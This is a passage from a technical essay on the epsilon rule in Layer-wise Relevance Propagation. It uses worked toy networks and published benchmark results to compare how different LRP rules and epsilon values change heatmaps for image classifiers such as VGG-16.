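$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{a_j + \varepsilon}\, c_j.$$

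Bassi and colleagues use LRP-0 in the output layer, so the recursion starts from the output weights, as the gradient does. The gradient follows the same recursion, but with 1 in place of $a_j / (a_j + \varepsilon)$ for every active neuron. Inactive neurons contribute zero in both cases. Bassi and colleagues call $a_j / (a_j + \varepsilon)$ the attenuated step. For a neuron without a bias, it equals the kept share.

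The formula can be implemented in a very short program, which they call LRP-Flex. The program changes every ReLU's backward pass to multiply by the attenuated step, uses the deep learning library to compute the gradient of the logit at the input, and multiplies the result by the input. Their PyTorch code is about a tenth as long as their earlier LRP implementation. The method needs ReLUs in all hidden layers. The network also must not reuse a ReLU module, because the program stores each module's output during the forward pass.

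The attenuated step depends only on a neuron's activation, so it reduces a weakly active neuron's influence equally, whether its output weight is large or small. In the two-input network, $h_2$ has five times the output weight of $h_1$, but even a modest epsilon removes most of $h_2$'s influence on the map.

In return, the map no longer jumps when a neuron switches on or off. The next table shows the two-input network as $x_1$ falls slightly below 1 while $x_2$ stays at 1. The epsilon of 0.1 applies only in the first layer, between the inputs and the hidden neurons.

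| $x_1$ | Activation of $h_2$ | Output | LRP-0 scores | Scores at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.50 | 17.0 and −13.5 | 9.44 and −6.28 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 2.99 | 16.5 and −13.5 | 3.20 and −0.35 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 2.92 | 1.92 and 1.00 | 1.86 and 0.97 |

Between the last two rows the output hardly changes, but the LRP-0 score of $x_1$ falls from 16.5 to 1.92 and the score of $x_2$ changes sign. This happens because $h_2$ crosses the point where the derivative of a ReLU jumps from 1 to 0. The attenuated step falls to zero continuously, reaching one half when the activation equals $\varepsilon$, so most of the change in the map happens before $h_2$ switches off. A deep network has many neurons near their switching points, which plausibly explains why LRP-0 maps differ so much between similar images and why a larger epsilon makes them more stable. A much smaller epsilon brings the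 jump back. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $x_1 = 0.97$, the attenuated step for $h_2$ is still 0.91.

Averaging over noisy inputs smooths the same jump differently. With the noise level Raulf and colleagues used, $h_2$ would be active in about 68% of the noisy copies of the input (1, 1), so the average would scale its messages by roughly that amount. Neurons that are barely inactive also contribute to the average, because some noisy copies activate them, whereas the epsilon rule leaves them at zero.

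### The map as a sum over paths

Applying the recursion from the output down to the inputs gives a formula for the whole map. A path runs from an input through one neuron in each hidden layer to the output. The relevance of an input is a sum over all the paths that start there:

$$R_i = x_i \sum_{\text{paths}} \left( w_{ij}\, w_{jk} \cdots w_{\text{out}} \right) \cdot \frac{a_j}{a_j + \varepsilon} \cdot \frac{a_k}{a_k + \varepsilon} \cdots$$

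The first bracket contains the weights along the path, and the factors after it are attenuated steps, one for each hidden neuron on the path. With $\varepsilon = 0$, a path counts fully if all its hidden neurons are active and zero otherwise, which gives the gradient again. The digit networks of Bach and colleagues have three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons, so the backward pass sums about 2.2 billion paths from each pixel to each output, without listing them individually.

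Each neuron on a path passes on only a fraction of its relevance, and these fractions multiply, so the same epsilon filters more strongly in a deeper network. If every neuron on a path has an activation ten times $\varepsilon$, each one passes on 91%. Three hidden layers then leave 75% of the path's weight, and the 15 ReLU layers of VGG-16 leave 24%. Paths through weakly active neurons lose more than others, which changes the pattern of the heatmap. If all paths lost the same fraction, the heatmap would only become paler, and rescaling it would undo the change.

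There is a limit to how much more they can lose. When $\varepsilon$ is far larger than every activation, each attenuated step is close to $a / \varepsilon$, and in a network with $D$ hidden layers the formula becomes

$$R_i \approx \frac{x_i}{\varepsilon^D} \sum_{\text{paths}} \left( w_{ij}\, w_{jk} \cdots w_{\text{out}} \right) \cdot a_j\, a_k \cdots$$

All the scores shrink toward zero, in line with the remark by Bach and colleagues that a very large stabilizer absorbs the relevance completely. But the factor $1 / \varepsilon^D$ is the same for every input, so it disappears in a rescaled heatmap. What remains is a fixed pattern in which each path counts in proportion to the product of its activations. Raising $\varepsilon$ further has almost no effect on it. (If the sums happened to be zero for every input, smaller terms would determine the pattern instead.)

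However large $\varepsilon$ becomes, the rule can favor a strongly active neuron over a weakly active one in the same layer by at most the ratio of their activations, which is 30 for $h_1$ and $h_2$. The rescaled map therefore doesn't keep getting sparser until a single input is left. This limit qualifies a common description of the rule, given in the online notes *Layer wise relevance propagation*, that only the most salient factors survive the absorption as the stabilizer grows.

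### Larger values in the two-input network

The next table shows how the scores in the two-input network change as $\varepsilon$ grows in the first layer, with both inputs at 1. The last column is the score of $x_2$ divided by that of $x_1$, the ratio visible in a rescaled heatmap.

| ε | Kept by $h_1$ | Kept by $h_2$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
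| 0 | 100% | 100% | 17 | −13.5 | 3.5 | −0.79 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 50% | 9.44 | −6.28 | 3.15 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 75% | 9% | 2.86 | −0.57 | 2.30 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 23% | 1% | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

The score of $x_2$ crosses zero at $\varepsilon \approx 2.61$ and becomes positive. As $\varepsilon$ grows further, the ratio rises toward its large-epsilon limit of 0.21. The map is sparsest at $\varepsilon \approx 2.61$, where $x_1$ has all the relevance, and becomes less sparse at larger values.

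Whether any of these maps is right depends on what the scores should measure. One common test is to set an input to zero, run the network again, and take the drop in output as that input's correct score. Without $x_1$, the strongly active neuron falls to 1 and the weakly active one switches off, so the output drops from 3.5 to 1 and $x_1$ should score 2.5. Without $x_2$, the activations become 2 and 3 and the output rises to 17, so $x_2$ should score −13.5.

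LRP-0 assigns $x_2$ exactly the right relevance. Both hidden neurons stay active as $x_2$ decreases, so the output changes linearly and the derivative predicts the whole change. LRP-0 assigns $x_1$ almost seven times too much relevance, because $h_2$ switches off once $x_1$ has lost 3.3% of its value. The output falls at a rate of 17 before that point and only 2 after it.

Raising epsilon to about 1.27 makes the score of $x_1$ match its true effect of 2.5, but it also shrinks the score of $x_2$ to −0.36, less than 3% of its true effect of −13.5. A reader who takes negative scores for noise and raises epsilon until they disappear would conclude that $x_2$ hardly matters, even though removing it changes the output more than five times as much as removing $x_1$.

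The repair of $x_1$ isn't visible in a rescaled heatmap. The ratio of the removal effects is −5.4. LRP-0 gives a ratio of −0.79, and every increase in $\varepsilon$ up to 2.61 moves it closer to zero and farther from −5.4.

The rule does better against a different standard, the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could join. With both inputs starting at zero, $x_1$ adds 17 if it joins first and 2.5 if it joins after $x_2$, for an average of 9.75. For $x_2$, the effects are 1 and −13.5, for an average of −6.25. The map at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ has scores of 9.44 and −6.28, close to both averages. They are close because the rule halves the messages of $h_2$ when $\varepsilon$ equals that neuron's activation, and averaging over the two orders does nearly the same. The match doesn't hold for other values of epsilon.

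In this network, the best epsilon is zero for predicting the effects of small input changes and about 0.1 for matching the Shapley values. No single value works for removal. Anyone who claims that filtering makes a map more faithful therefore needs to say by which standard.

### What the Taylor reading adds

In deep Taylor decomposition, the same filtering moves each neuron's reference point from the origin toward the actual activations. The derivation takes a few lines. For an active neuron without a bias, treat the factor $c_j$ as a constant, so that its relevance is $c_j \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$. Expand this function around a reference point at a fraction $\delta$ of the actual activations. Its value there is $\delta R_j$, and the first-order term for input $i$ is

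$$(a_i - \delta a_i)\, w_{ij}\, c_j = (1 - \delta)\, a_i w_{ij}\, \frac{R_j}{a_j}.$$

With $\delta = \varepsilon / (a_j + \varepsilon)$, this is the message of the epsilon rule.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that under LRP rules in general, the reference point differs from neuron to neuron. A large epsilon makes these differences large. In the two-input network at $\varepsilon = 1$, the reference point is at 25% of the actual inputs for $h_1$ and at 91% for $h_2$. The final map adds an explanation of most of $h_1$'s activation to one of the last tenth of $h_2$'s, so no single baseline input corresponds to the map.

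Bassi and colleagues use the Taylor framework to justify the filtering, arguing that the epsilon rule has a smaller approximation error than LRP-0, but this can't be the whole reason. Without a bias, the function above is linear between the origin and the actual activations, so a first-order expansion from any point on that line segment is exact. In the two-input network, the factors $c_j$ are the output weights, 1 and 5, which really are constant. There is no approximation error to reduce, but $\varepsilon = 1$ still changes the scores from 17 and −13.5 to 2.86 and −0.57.

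A nearer reference point can reduce error in two situations. In a deeper network, $c_j$ changes as neurons in higher layers switch on and off, so treating it as constant is safer over a short distance. When the bias is negative, the neuron is inactive at the origin, but a nearer point can lie where it is active. The theory does not establish how often either situation makes a map more accurate, so this must be tested empirically.

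### Coarser, sparser and more faithful maps

Descriptions of how epsilon changes real heatmaps tend to conflate sparsity, coarseness and faithfulness. A map is sparser if fewer inputs hold most of the relevance. It is coarser if neighboring pixels have similar scores, so that fine detail disappears. It is more faithful if its scores better match the effects of the inputs on the output. Take four neighboring pixels with scores of 5, −4, 5 and −4. Changing each score to 0.5 makes the map coarser but no sparser, and moving the total of 2 onto one pixel makes it sparser but no coarser. Whether either change makes the map more faithful depends on how the inputs affect the output. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) reports that stability and target sensitivity are distinct factors in explanation quality, based on a spectral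 analysis of explanations. The continuous switching of the attenuated step is relevant to stability.

Bach and colleagues compared relevance maps at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 100$ for photographs that included a rooster, a black widow spider, a tabby cat and an espresso cup. They used a pretrained network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The maps at 0.01 had finer detail and more negative relevance than those at 100, and other pairs of small and large values gave the same contrast.

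Bach and colleagues attribute the loss of negative relevance to the kind of cancellation that occurs in $h_2$, which turns much of a neuron's relevance into negative messages. A large epsilon suppresses those messages but preserves the messages from neurons with large pre-activations, which should mostly have positive relevance when the explained score is positive. With fewer negative scores between the positive ones, the map also looks less granular. They call this a qualitative argument that they checked on a small number of images.

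The argument fits the two-input network, where $h_2$ sends the only negative message, but it doesn't cover all negative evidence. Epsilon removes negative scores that come from cancellation inside weakly active neurons and largely preserves those from strongly active neurons with negative outgoing weights. For example, a hidden neuron with an activation of 10 and an output weight of −1 lowers the score, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it keeps 91% of its negative relevance.

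These photographs are evidence that a larger epsilon makes maps coarser and more positive. Bach and colleagues didn't measure sparsity on them or test which epsilon gave maps that better predicted the network's behavior. They did test maps by inverting pixels, but only on handwritten digits and with LRP-0. A cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful. In the picture of the tabby cat, for example, the map also marked the road surface under the animal, which resembles fur in color and texture. If the network did use the road, a map without it would look better but be less faithful.

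Bassi and colleagues used the epsilon rule in training. Their method, ISNet, computes LRP maps as the network trains and penalizes relevance in the image's background, so that the network learns to ignore the background. They set $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and, for comparison, trained a version that penalizes gradient times input instead.

The hardest test used photographs of 120 dog breeds, each with a number in the background that identified the breed. An ordinary 50-layer network had an area under the ROC curve of 1 (perfect) with the numbers present and 0.547 (near the chance level of 0.5) without them, so it had learned to rely almost entirely on the numbers.

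| Training method | Number present | Number removed | Misleading number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0.547 | 0.454 |
| Penalty on gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Selective ISNet | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Dual ISNet | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

Training with gradient times input failed to converge properly, and the network learned almost nothing. The gap was small on handwritten digits with an 18-layer network, where the gradient times input version classified 94.9% correctly and the three ISNets between 96.7% and 98.3%. It was large again on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, with an F1 score of 0.32 for gradient times input and 0.72 to 0.77 for the ISNets. Bassi and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which gets worse for gradient times input as networks get deeper and images get larger.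 They also report that training with the epsilon rule converged more stably in earlier work on ISNet.

Dual ISNet's lead doesn't come from epsilon alone, because it also penalizes a second map, made with a rule that passes on only positive contributions. The other two ISNets propagate relevance with the epsilon rule, apart from an optional special rule in the first layer, and still do far better than gradient times input.

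An epsilon as small as 0.01 matters because the depth of the network magnifies its effect. A path through 49 ReLUs keeps 61% of its weight if every neuron on it has an activation of 1, but less than 1% if every activation is 0.1. Besides noise, there may be another reason that epsilon matters. To reduce the penalty, training uses the derivative of the map with respect to the network's weights. The attenuated step has a slope wherever the neuron is active, whereas the ordinary ReLU derivative is flat on both sides of its jump and so gives no information about how close a neuron is to switching off.

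These results mainly show that epsilon makes a map a better training signal, not that it makes the map describe a finished network more faithfully. They are still indirect evidence of faithfulness. The ISNets scored the same whether the number was present, missing or misleading, so they had stopped using it. If the epsilon maps had missed much of the background's influence, training could have lowered the penalty while the network went on using the numbers. Bassi and colleagues describe that outcome for training on Grad-CAM, another explanation method, in the X-ray task. The maps at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ therefore captured enough of the background's influence for training to remove it. Larger values remain untested there.

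The 2026 study *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* gives a numerical comparison on a much smaller network, with three hidden ReLU layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons. The network makes short-term forecasts of the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a standard model of chaos. The study applies the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in every layer, calls this value relatively large, and describes the result as a smoother redistribution. Across 500 states of the system, the signed scores still had a correlation of 0.95 with those of gradient times input. Using the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in one layer reduced that correlation to 0.68.

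The path formula suggests why so little changed. If typical activations are near 1, each path keeps about 75% of its weight after three hidden layers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and a uniform loss doesn't affect a correlation. Some of the remaining difference may come from the output layer, because the rule was also applied there and removes a larger share of the relevance when the output is small. In a regression task, where outputs often pass near zero, the scores for different states are then no longer on the same scale.

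The study used one value of epsilon, so it can't show a trend, and with only three inputs a map can't become much sparser or coarser. The study also scored the explanations against references computed from the Lorenz equations, and those from the epsilon rule and from gradient times input both agreed well with the reference built for their type of method. That agreement depends as much on how well the network learned the physics as on how well the map describes the network. Accurate forecasts don't establish that the network learned the physics, since its explanations often agreed worst with the equations in the stable regions where it forecast best.

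## Deciding which layers get the epsilon rule

Two published LRP recipes for image classifiers apply the epsilon rule to different layers. The first applies it to the dense layers, as users are often advised to do, and uses epsilon for numerical stability. The second applies LRP-0 to the dense layers and the epsilon rule to the upper convolutional layers, where epsilon acts as a filter.

### Two recipes for VGG-16

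Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a practice that had spread among LRP users without anyone testing it. In the dense layers near the output, people used LRP-0 or the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon$ far below 1. In the convolutional layers, they used the alpha-beta rule, usually with $\alpha$ equal to 1 or 2. At the input layer, they used the flat rule or the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$-rule, which accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Some users extended the flat rule to several of the lowest layers to get a coarser map.

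Montavon uses a different recipe in the VGG-16 part of the tutorial, following a 2019 overview chapter. The code gives every module in the network a number, including ReLUs and pooling layers. Modules 1 to 16 get the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$, modules 17 to 30 get the epsilon rule with a filtering epsilon, and the dense layers, which start at module 31, get LRP-0.

| Part of VGG-16 | Kohlbrenner and colleagues | Montavon |
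|---|---|---|
| Dense layers | LRP-0, or epsilon far below 1 | LRP-0 |
| Upper convolutions (17–30) | Alpha-beta | Filtering epsilon |
| Lower convolutions (1–16) | Alpha-beta | Gamma |
| First convolution (0) | Usually flat or $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ | $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ |

The two recipes are nearly equivalent on the dense layers, since an epsilon used only for numerical stability hardly changes the relevance messages. They differ on the upper convolutions, the only layers where either recipe uses epsilon as a filter.

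Montavon's layer numbers include ReLUs and pooling layers, so layer 17 is the eighth convolutional layer, and layers 17 to 30 contain six convolutions and two pooling layers. The code treats max pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, so epsilon also filters relevance at those two pooling layers. The code also converts the dense layers into equivalent convolutions at the start, so assigning rules by layer type after that would give the dense layers the wrong rule.

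The words "upper" and "lower" are also used inconsistently. Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, calls the layers next to the output "lower", but lists LRP-0 for "upper" layers and gamma for "lower" ones. That list matches Montavon's code only if "upper" means near the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) assigns the gamma rule to the upper layers of deep classifiers, the reverse of Montavon's code. It helps to check which layers are nearest the input before copying a recipe.

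### The layer that produces the logit

The choice between LRP-0 and the epsilon rule in the output layer has no effect on a rescaled heatmap, as long as the user explains a single logit.

Let the explained logit be $f$, which is not zero, and let $w_i$ be the weight from hidden neuron $i$ to that output. The output neuron's relevance and its pre-activation are both $f$. The epsilon rule therefore gives neuron $i$

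$$R_i = \frac{a_i w_i}{f + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(f)}\, f = \kappa\, a_i w_i, \qquad \kappa = \frac{|f|}{|f| + \varepsilon}.$$

LRP-0 gives $a_i w_i$, so epsilon multiplies the relevance of every neuron in the top hidden layer by the same factor $\kappa$. Under all the rules described so far, a message is the neuron's relevance times a number that depends only on weights, activations and fixed parameters such as $\varepsilon$, so every score in the layers below is also multiplied by $\kappa$. The factor disappears when the user divides the map by its largest score.

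VGG-16 has three dense layers, so epsilon can change the pattern of its maps only in the lower two. ResNet-family classifiers have a single dense layer after the convolutions, so choosing between epsilon and LRP-0 there makes no difference to the pattern. Bassi and colleagues call LRP-0 a standard choice for this layer.

The proof no longer applies when the backward pass starts from several outputs, because each logit has its own factor. For one picture in the study by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, VGG-16 gave "Bernese Mountain Dog" a logit of 10.42 and "French Bulldog" a logit of 2.47. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the output layer, the relevance map for the first breed would shrink to 91% of its size and the map for the second to 71%. Subtracting the second map from the first, to see why the network scored the first breed higher, would therefore give a different pattern than with LRP-0.

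The alpha-beta rule does change the pattern in the output layer, even for a single logit. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the neurons that raise the logit receive relevance. When the logit is negative, the rule divides a negative amount among those neurons, so supporting evidence gets negative scores. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that this can invert the sign of the whole map. LRP-0 and the epsilon rule avoid the problem because the sign of $f$ cancels in the formula above.

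### Negative contributions and mixed neurons

The main argument for using LRP-0 or a small epsilon in the dense layers is that these rules keep negative contributions. A classifier often tells two classes apart by subtracting evidence for one from evidence for the other, and a rule that drops negative terms leaves out the subtracted evidence.

A small network can test this argument. Let $c$ be the amount of cat evidence in a picture and $d$ the amount of dog evidence. Two hidden ReLU neurons each respond to both animals, and the cat logit separates them again:

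$$h_1 = 2c + d, \qquad h_2 = c + 2d, \qquad f_{\text{cat}} = 2h_1 - h_2 = 3c.$$

In a picture with a small cat and a large dog, the cat evidence is $c = 1$ and the dog evidence is $d = 4$. The hidden neurons have activations of 6 and 9, and the cat logit is 3. The cat logit doesn't depend on $d$, so a correct explanation gives the dog evidence a score of zero. In the table, the two epsilon rows use LRP-0 in the output layer and the epsilon rule in the layer below, while each of the other rows uses the same rule in both layers.

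| Rule | Score of cat evidence | Score of dog evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.53 | −0.34 |
| Epsilon, ε = 9 | 1.10 | −0.80 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 2 |

The alpha-beta rule gives the dog twice as much relevance as the cat when explaining the "cat" output. This is because it sends all the relevance to $h_1$, the only neuron that raises the cat logit, and $h_1$ gets most of its activation from the dog. LRP-0 also sends 8 units of relevance to the dog through $h_1$, but the negative message through $h_2$ cancels all 8.

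This cancellation requires both neurons to pass down the same fraction of their relevance. An epsilon large enough to filter relevance removes a larger fraction from $h_1$ than from $h_2$, because $h_1$ has the smaller activation, so the evidence for the dog appears to count against the cat. The example therefore supports using LRP-0 or a very small epsilon, rather than a large one, in layers that separate classes.

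Another common argument is that the dense layers mix the concepts of many classes. VGG-16 has 4,096 neurons in each hidden dense layer and 1,000 classes, or about four neurons per class, so many neurons probably serve several classes. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input, which depend only on the function the network computes, not on how its hidden neurons encode it. If $h_1$ responded only to cats and $h_2$ only to dogs, with $f_{\text{cat}} = 3h_1$, LRP-0 would still give 3 and 0. The alpha-beta rule would then also give 3 and 0, so its error above came from the mixing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the general point that specialized LRP rules can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function.

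However, the neuron count is weak evidence for treating the dense layers differently from the convolutions. The upper convolutions of VGG-16 have only 512 channels, about half a channel per class, so by this count they should be even more mixed than the dense layers. A convolutional layer may need fewer channels because each position covers only part of the image and many classes share the same parts, but the neuron count can't establish this because it doesn't measure what the neurons represent.

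Dropping the negative terms also causes a problem that grows with depth. When all shares are positive, each layer averages the relevance it receives, which makes different explanations more alike. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 30% to the other. The explanation of one class starts with all its relevance on the left neuron, and the explanation of another class starts with all of it on the right. After one layer, the left neuron has 70% of the relevance in the first explanation and 30% in the second. After three layers, it has 53% and 47%, so the two explanations are almost the same.

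Signed shares can be negative or greater than 1, so the difference between two explanations does not have to shrink. Noise can also grow for the same reason, which is a reason not to keep the signs in every layer. Dropping them is safer in convolutional layers, where a neuron can send relevance only to its own small patch of the layer below. If the dense layers have already sent the relevance to the right part of the picture, averaging within small patches can't move it far.

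Kohlbrenner and colleagues came close to testing this idea directly with heatmaps for a picture of a dog and a cat. They applied the flat rule to all of VGG-16's convolutional and pooling layers. The flat rule ignores weights and activations, so any difference between the "dog" map and the "cat" map had to come from the dense layers. The maps were very coarse but still highlighted the correct animal. With the alpha-beta rule in every layer, the maps for the two animals highlighted much the same areas.

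### Few layers crossed, and no flat rule

Gradient noise also matters less in the dense layers, because relevance reaches them first. In VGG-16, relevance passes through only two ReLUs in the dense layers, then 13 more in the convolutional layers. Under Balduzzi and colleagues' halving law for untrained networks, a quarter of the correlation between gradients would remain after two layers, and about 1/33,000 after 15.

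*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) supports this by comparing explanations at different depths. At the final layer, the epsilon rule performed well, about on par with gradient times input. Good results at the input required the gamma rule in the convolutions, with the epsilon rule still in the dense layers. The study tested five values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.25, plus the limit as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 amounts to using the epsilon rule in the convolutions too. Larger values gave good localization at every depth in both networks tested, so the epsilon rule's problems built up in the convolutions.

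Low noise makes LRP-0 tolerable in the dense layers, but the reason to prefer it to other rules has to come from the negative contributions. The argument also depends on a layer's position, not its type, since ten dense layers in a row would accumulate noise just as a stack of convolutions does.

The last argument concerns only the flat rule, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues call unsuitable for dense layers. If a dense layer has $n$ inputs, the flat rule gives every one of them

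$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{R_j}{n},$$

which doesn't depend on $i$. The first dense layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs, covering 7 by 7 positions with 512 channels each, and all of them would get the same score. The information about where the object is would be lost at that point, and the layers below could not recover it. In a convolutional layer, the flat rule only spreads relevance evenly over a small patch. This excludes one rule from the dense layers but doesn't help to choose among the others.

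### Measuring the composite on two image collections

Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure whether the composite strategy improves on a single rule. They used pictures in which people had drawn boxes around the objects, and computed the share of the positive relevance that fell inside the box of the explained class:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}.$$

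Here $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and of the whole picture. The weighted score $\mu_w$ is 1 when relevance is spread evenly over the picture. It gives small objects more influence, because an object that fills a twentieth of the picture can score up to 20, while one that fills half can score at most 2.

The first dataset was Pascal VOC 2007, with about 10,000 images that often contain objects of several classes. The researchers used the CaffeNet network and explained each class present in an image, which gave about 15,000 measurements. The second dataset was the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each with bounding boxes for only one class, and for these they used VGG-16. They always explained the correct class, whatever the network had predicted.

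Three of the tested configurations show what happens when the rule changes in only one part of the network:

| Dense layers | Convolutional layers | $\mu_w$ on VOC | $\mu_w$ on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, α = 1 | Alpha-beta, α = 1 | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Epsilon or LRP-0 | Alpha-beta, α = 1 | 2.664 | 1.704 |

The first and third rows differ only in the dense layers. Replacing the alpha-beta rule there raised the score by 79% on VOC but by only 6% on ImageNet. The second and third rows differ only in the convolutions, where the alpha-beta rule raised the score by about a quarter on both datasets.

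The large gap between 79% and 6% is consistent with the argument about negative contributions. VOC pictures often contain several kinds of object, so a map that marks all of them scores worse. Marking every object lowers the score less on ImageNet, where only one class has a box. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give the same explanation for the poor VOC results of the uniform alpha-beta rule. The networks also differed between the two datasets, so the type of picture may not explain the whole gap.

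The gain on ImageNet also depends on the weighting. Without it, the average share of relevance inside the box fell slightly, from 0.699 to 0.690, when the rule for the dense layers changed. For objects that covered at most a quarter of the picture, the unweighted share rose from 0.306 to 0.347. On VOC, it rose from 0.403 to 0.539.

Setting $\alpha = 2$ gave a similar result on VOC, where changing the dense layers raised the weighted score from 1.843 to 2.475. In the ImageNet results, the label for the uniform rule with $\alpha = 2$ appears twice with different scores, so the same comparison isn't possible.

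Uniform LRP-0 did much worse on ImageNet than on VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to gradient shattering, which builds up with depth. They count 21 layers in VGG-16 and 13 in CaffeNet.

These results support a signed rule in the dense layers, but they contain no information about the size of epsilon. Kohlbrenner and colleagues omitted the uniform epsilon rule from their results because it scored identically to LRP-0. The composite they describe uses either LRP-0 or an epsilon far below 1 in the dense layers, and no configuration used a filtering epsilon in any layer.

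*MambaLRP* (2024) made a related comparison in Vision Mamba, an image model in which every block contains both convolutions and linear projections, which are dense layers applied separately at each position. The study tried the gamma rule and LRP-0, but not the epsilon rule, in all eight combinations for the input projections, the output projections and the convolutions, with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.25. The best score, 4.715, came from using gamma only in the convolutions. LRP-0 everywhere scored 4.684, and gamma everywhere scored 4.196. The choice of rule mattered far more in the projections than in the convolutions. Because the projections occur throughout the network, this result suggests that in this model LRP-0 worked better than gamma in dense layers even far from the output.

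### A benchmark where a single rule won

The composite strategy does not always perform best. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested explanations on computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain gray surface in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. The network answers a question about each scene, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The program that generates the question also identifies the objects needed to answer it, so the benchmark has an exact pixel mask of those objects instead of a hand-drawn box. The benchmark contains 10,000 images and about 140,000 questions, of which 39,761 concern a single object.

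The benchmark uses two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the $K$ most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. On this benchmark, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ throughout the network beat a composite that mixed alpha-beta with the epsilon rule.

This looks like the opposite of the VOC result, where the uniform alpha-beta rule was the worst configuration tested. A difference between the networks could explain this. Arras and colleagues point out that an image classifier processes a picture the same way whichever class the user later explains, and only the final linear layer combines the features into separate class scores. An explanation that ignores negative weights in that layer has little left to distinguish the classes. In the question-answering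 network, the question changes the hidden activations. If the question is about the cyan sphere, neurons that respond to the sphere can be strongly active and the others weakly active, so even a rule without negative terms can highlight the right object.

The dense layers also have a different place in this network, a Relation Network that compares every pair of positions in the image. It has four convolutional layers followed by at least seven dense ones. Relevance crosses most of the network before it reaches a convolution, so the argument that little noise has built up no longer holds. Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them.

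The comparison is also limited because Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method on the same benchmark they used to report results. They converted signed maps to positive ones in ten ways and reported the best for each method and score. They acknowledge that users normally have no such benchmark to tune on. The result therefore shows which LRP variant can do best on this task, but that variant may not be best for a different network.

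### Localization is not faithfulness

The VOC, ImageNet and CLEVR-XAI scores measure whether relevance falls on the right object, but the network may have used something else, like the road under the tabby cat. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and others that wrongly detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. An accurate explanation of the sheep error would have to assign relevance to the grass, which would lower its localization score.

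Kohlbrenner and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked how much their two networks relied on the objects. They replaced either the object or the rest of the picture with the average color. The logit consistently fell more when they replaced the object, especially when the object was small. This justifies using the score as an average over thousands of pictures, but it doesn't show that the background was irrelevant in any particular one. When two rules differ by a few percent, as with the dense layers on ImageNet, the rule with the better score could be the one that hides more of the background's real influence.

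Their score also includes only positive relevance. In the cat-and-dog network, the dog's relevance is 0 under LRP-0 and −0.80 under the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 9$. If the box is around the cat, all the positive relevance in both maps falls inside it, and both get a perfect score of 1. The score is unaffected by the error that the filtering epsilon introduced, so even a study that varied epsilon in the dense layers could have missed this kind of damage.

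Researchers also disagree about whether maps for different classes should differ. Kohlbrenner and colleagues say that VGG-16 has learned that a dog is not a cat, even though each training picture had only one label, and they think maps that separate the two animals reflect this correctly. Arras and colleagues doubt that separation is the right goal for such a network. It detects all the important features in a picture regardless of class, so they don't find similar maps for different classes surprising.

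A removal test could settle this for a given picture. If hiding the dog raises the cat logit, the map should show the dog in blue, and if the logit stays the same, the dog should have no relevance. But the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and Arras and colleagues warn that this can make the network's output unreliable.

### Epsilon in the upper convolutions

In Montavon's recipe, there is less evidence for the filtering epsilon than for the signed rule in the dense layers. The filtering epsilon is a compromise for the middle of the network, where relevance has already passed back through the dense layers that separate the classes but is still many layers from the pixels. It keeps the negative contributions for six more convolutions and weakens the paths through neurons with small pre-activations. The lower half of the network uses the gamma rule.

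The filtering is strong. Montavon sets $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of the root mean square of each layer's pre-activations. A neuron without a bias whose pre-activation equals that root mean square passes on 80% of its relevance. A path through eight such neurons, one in each of the six convolutions and two pooling layers, keeps 17% of its weight. If the pre-activations are only a quarter as large, each neuron passes on half of its relevance and the path keeps 0.4% of its weight.

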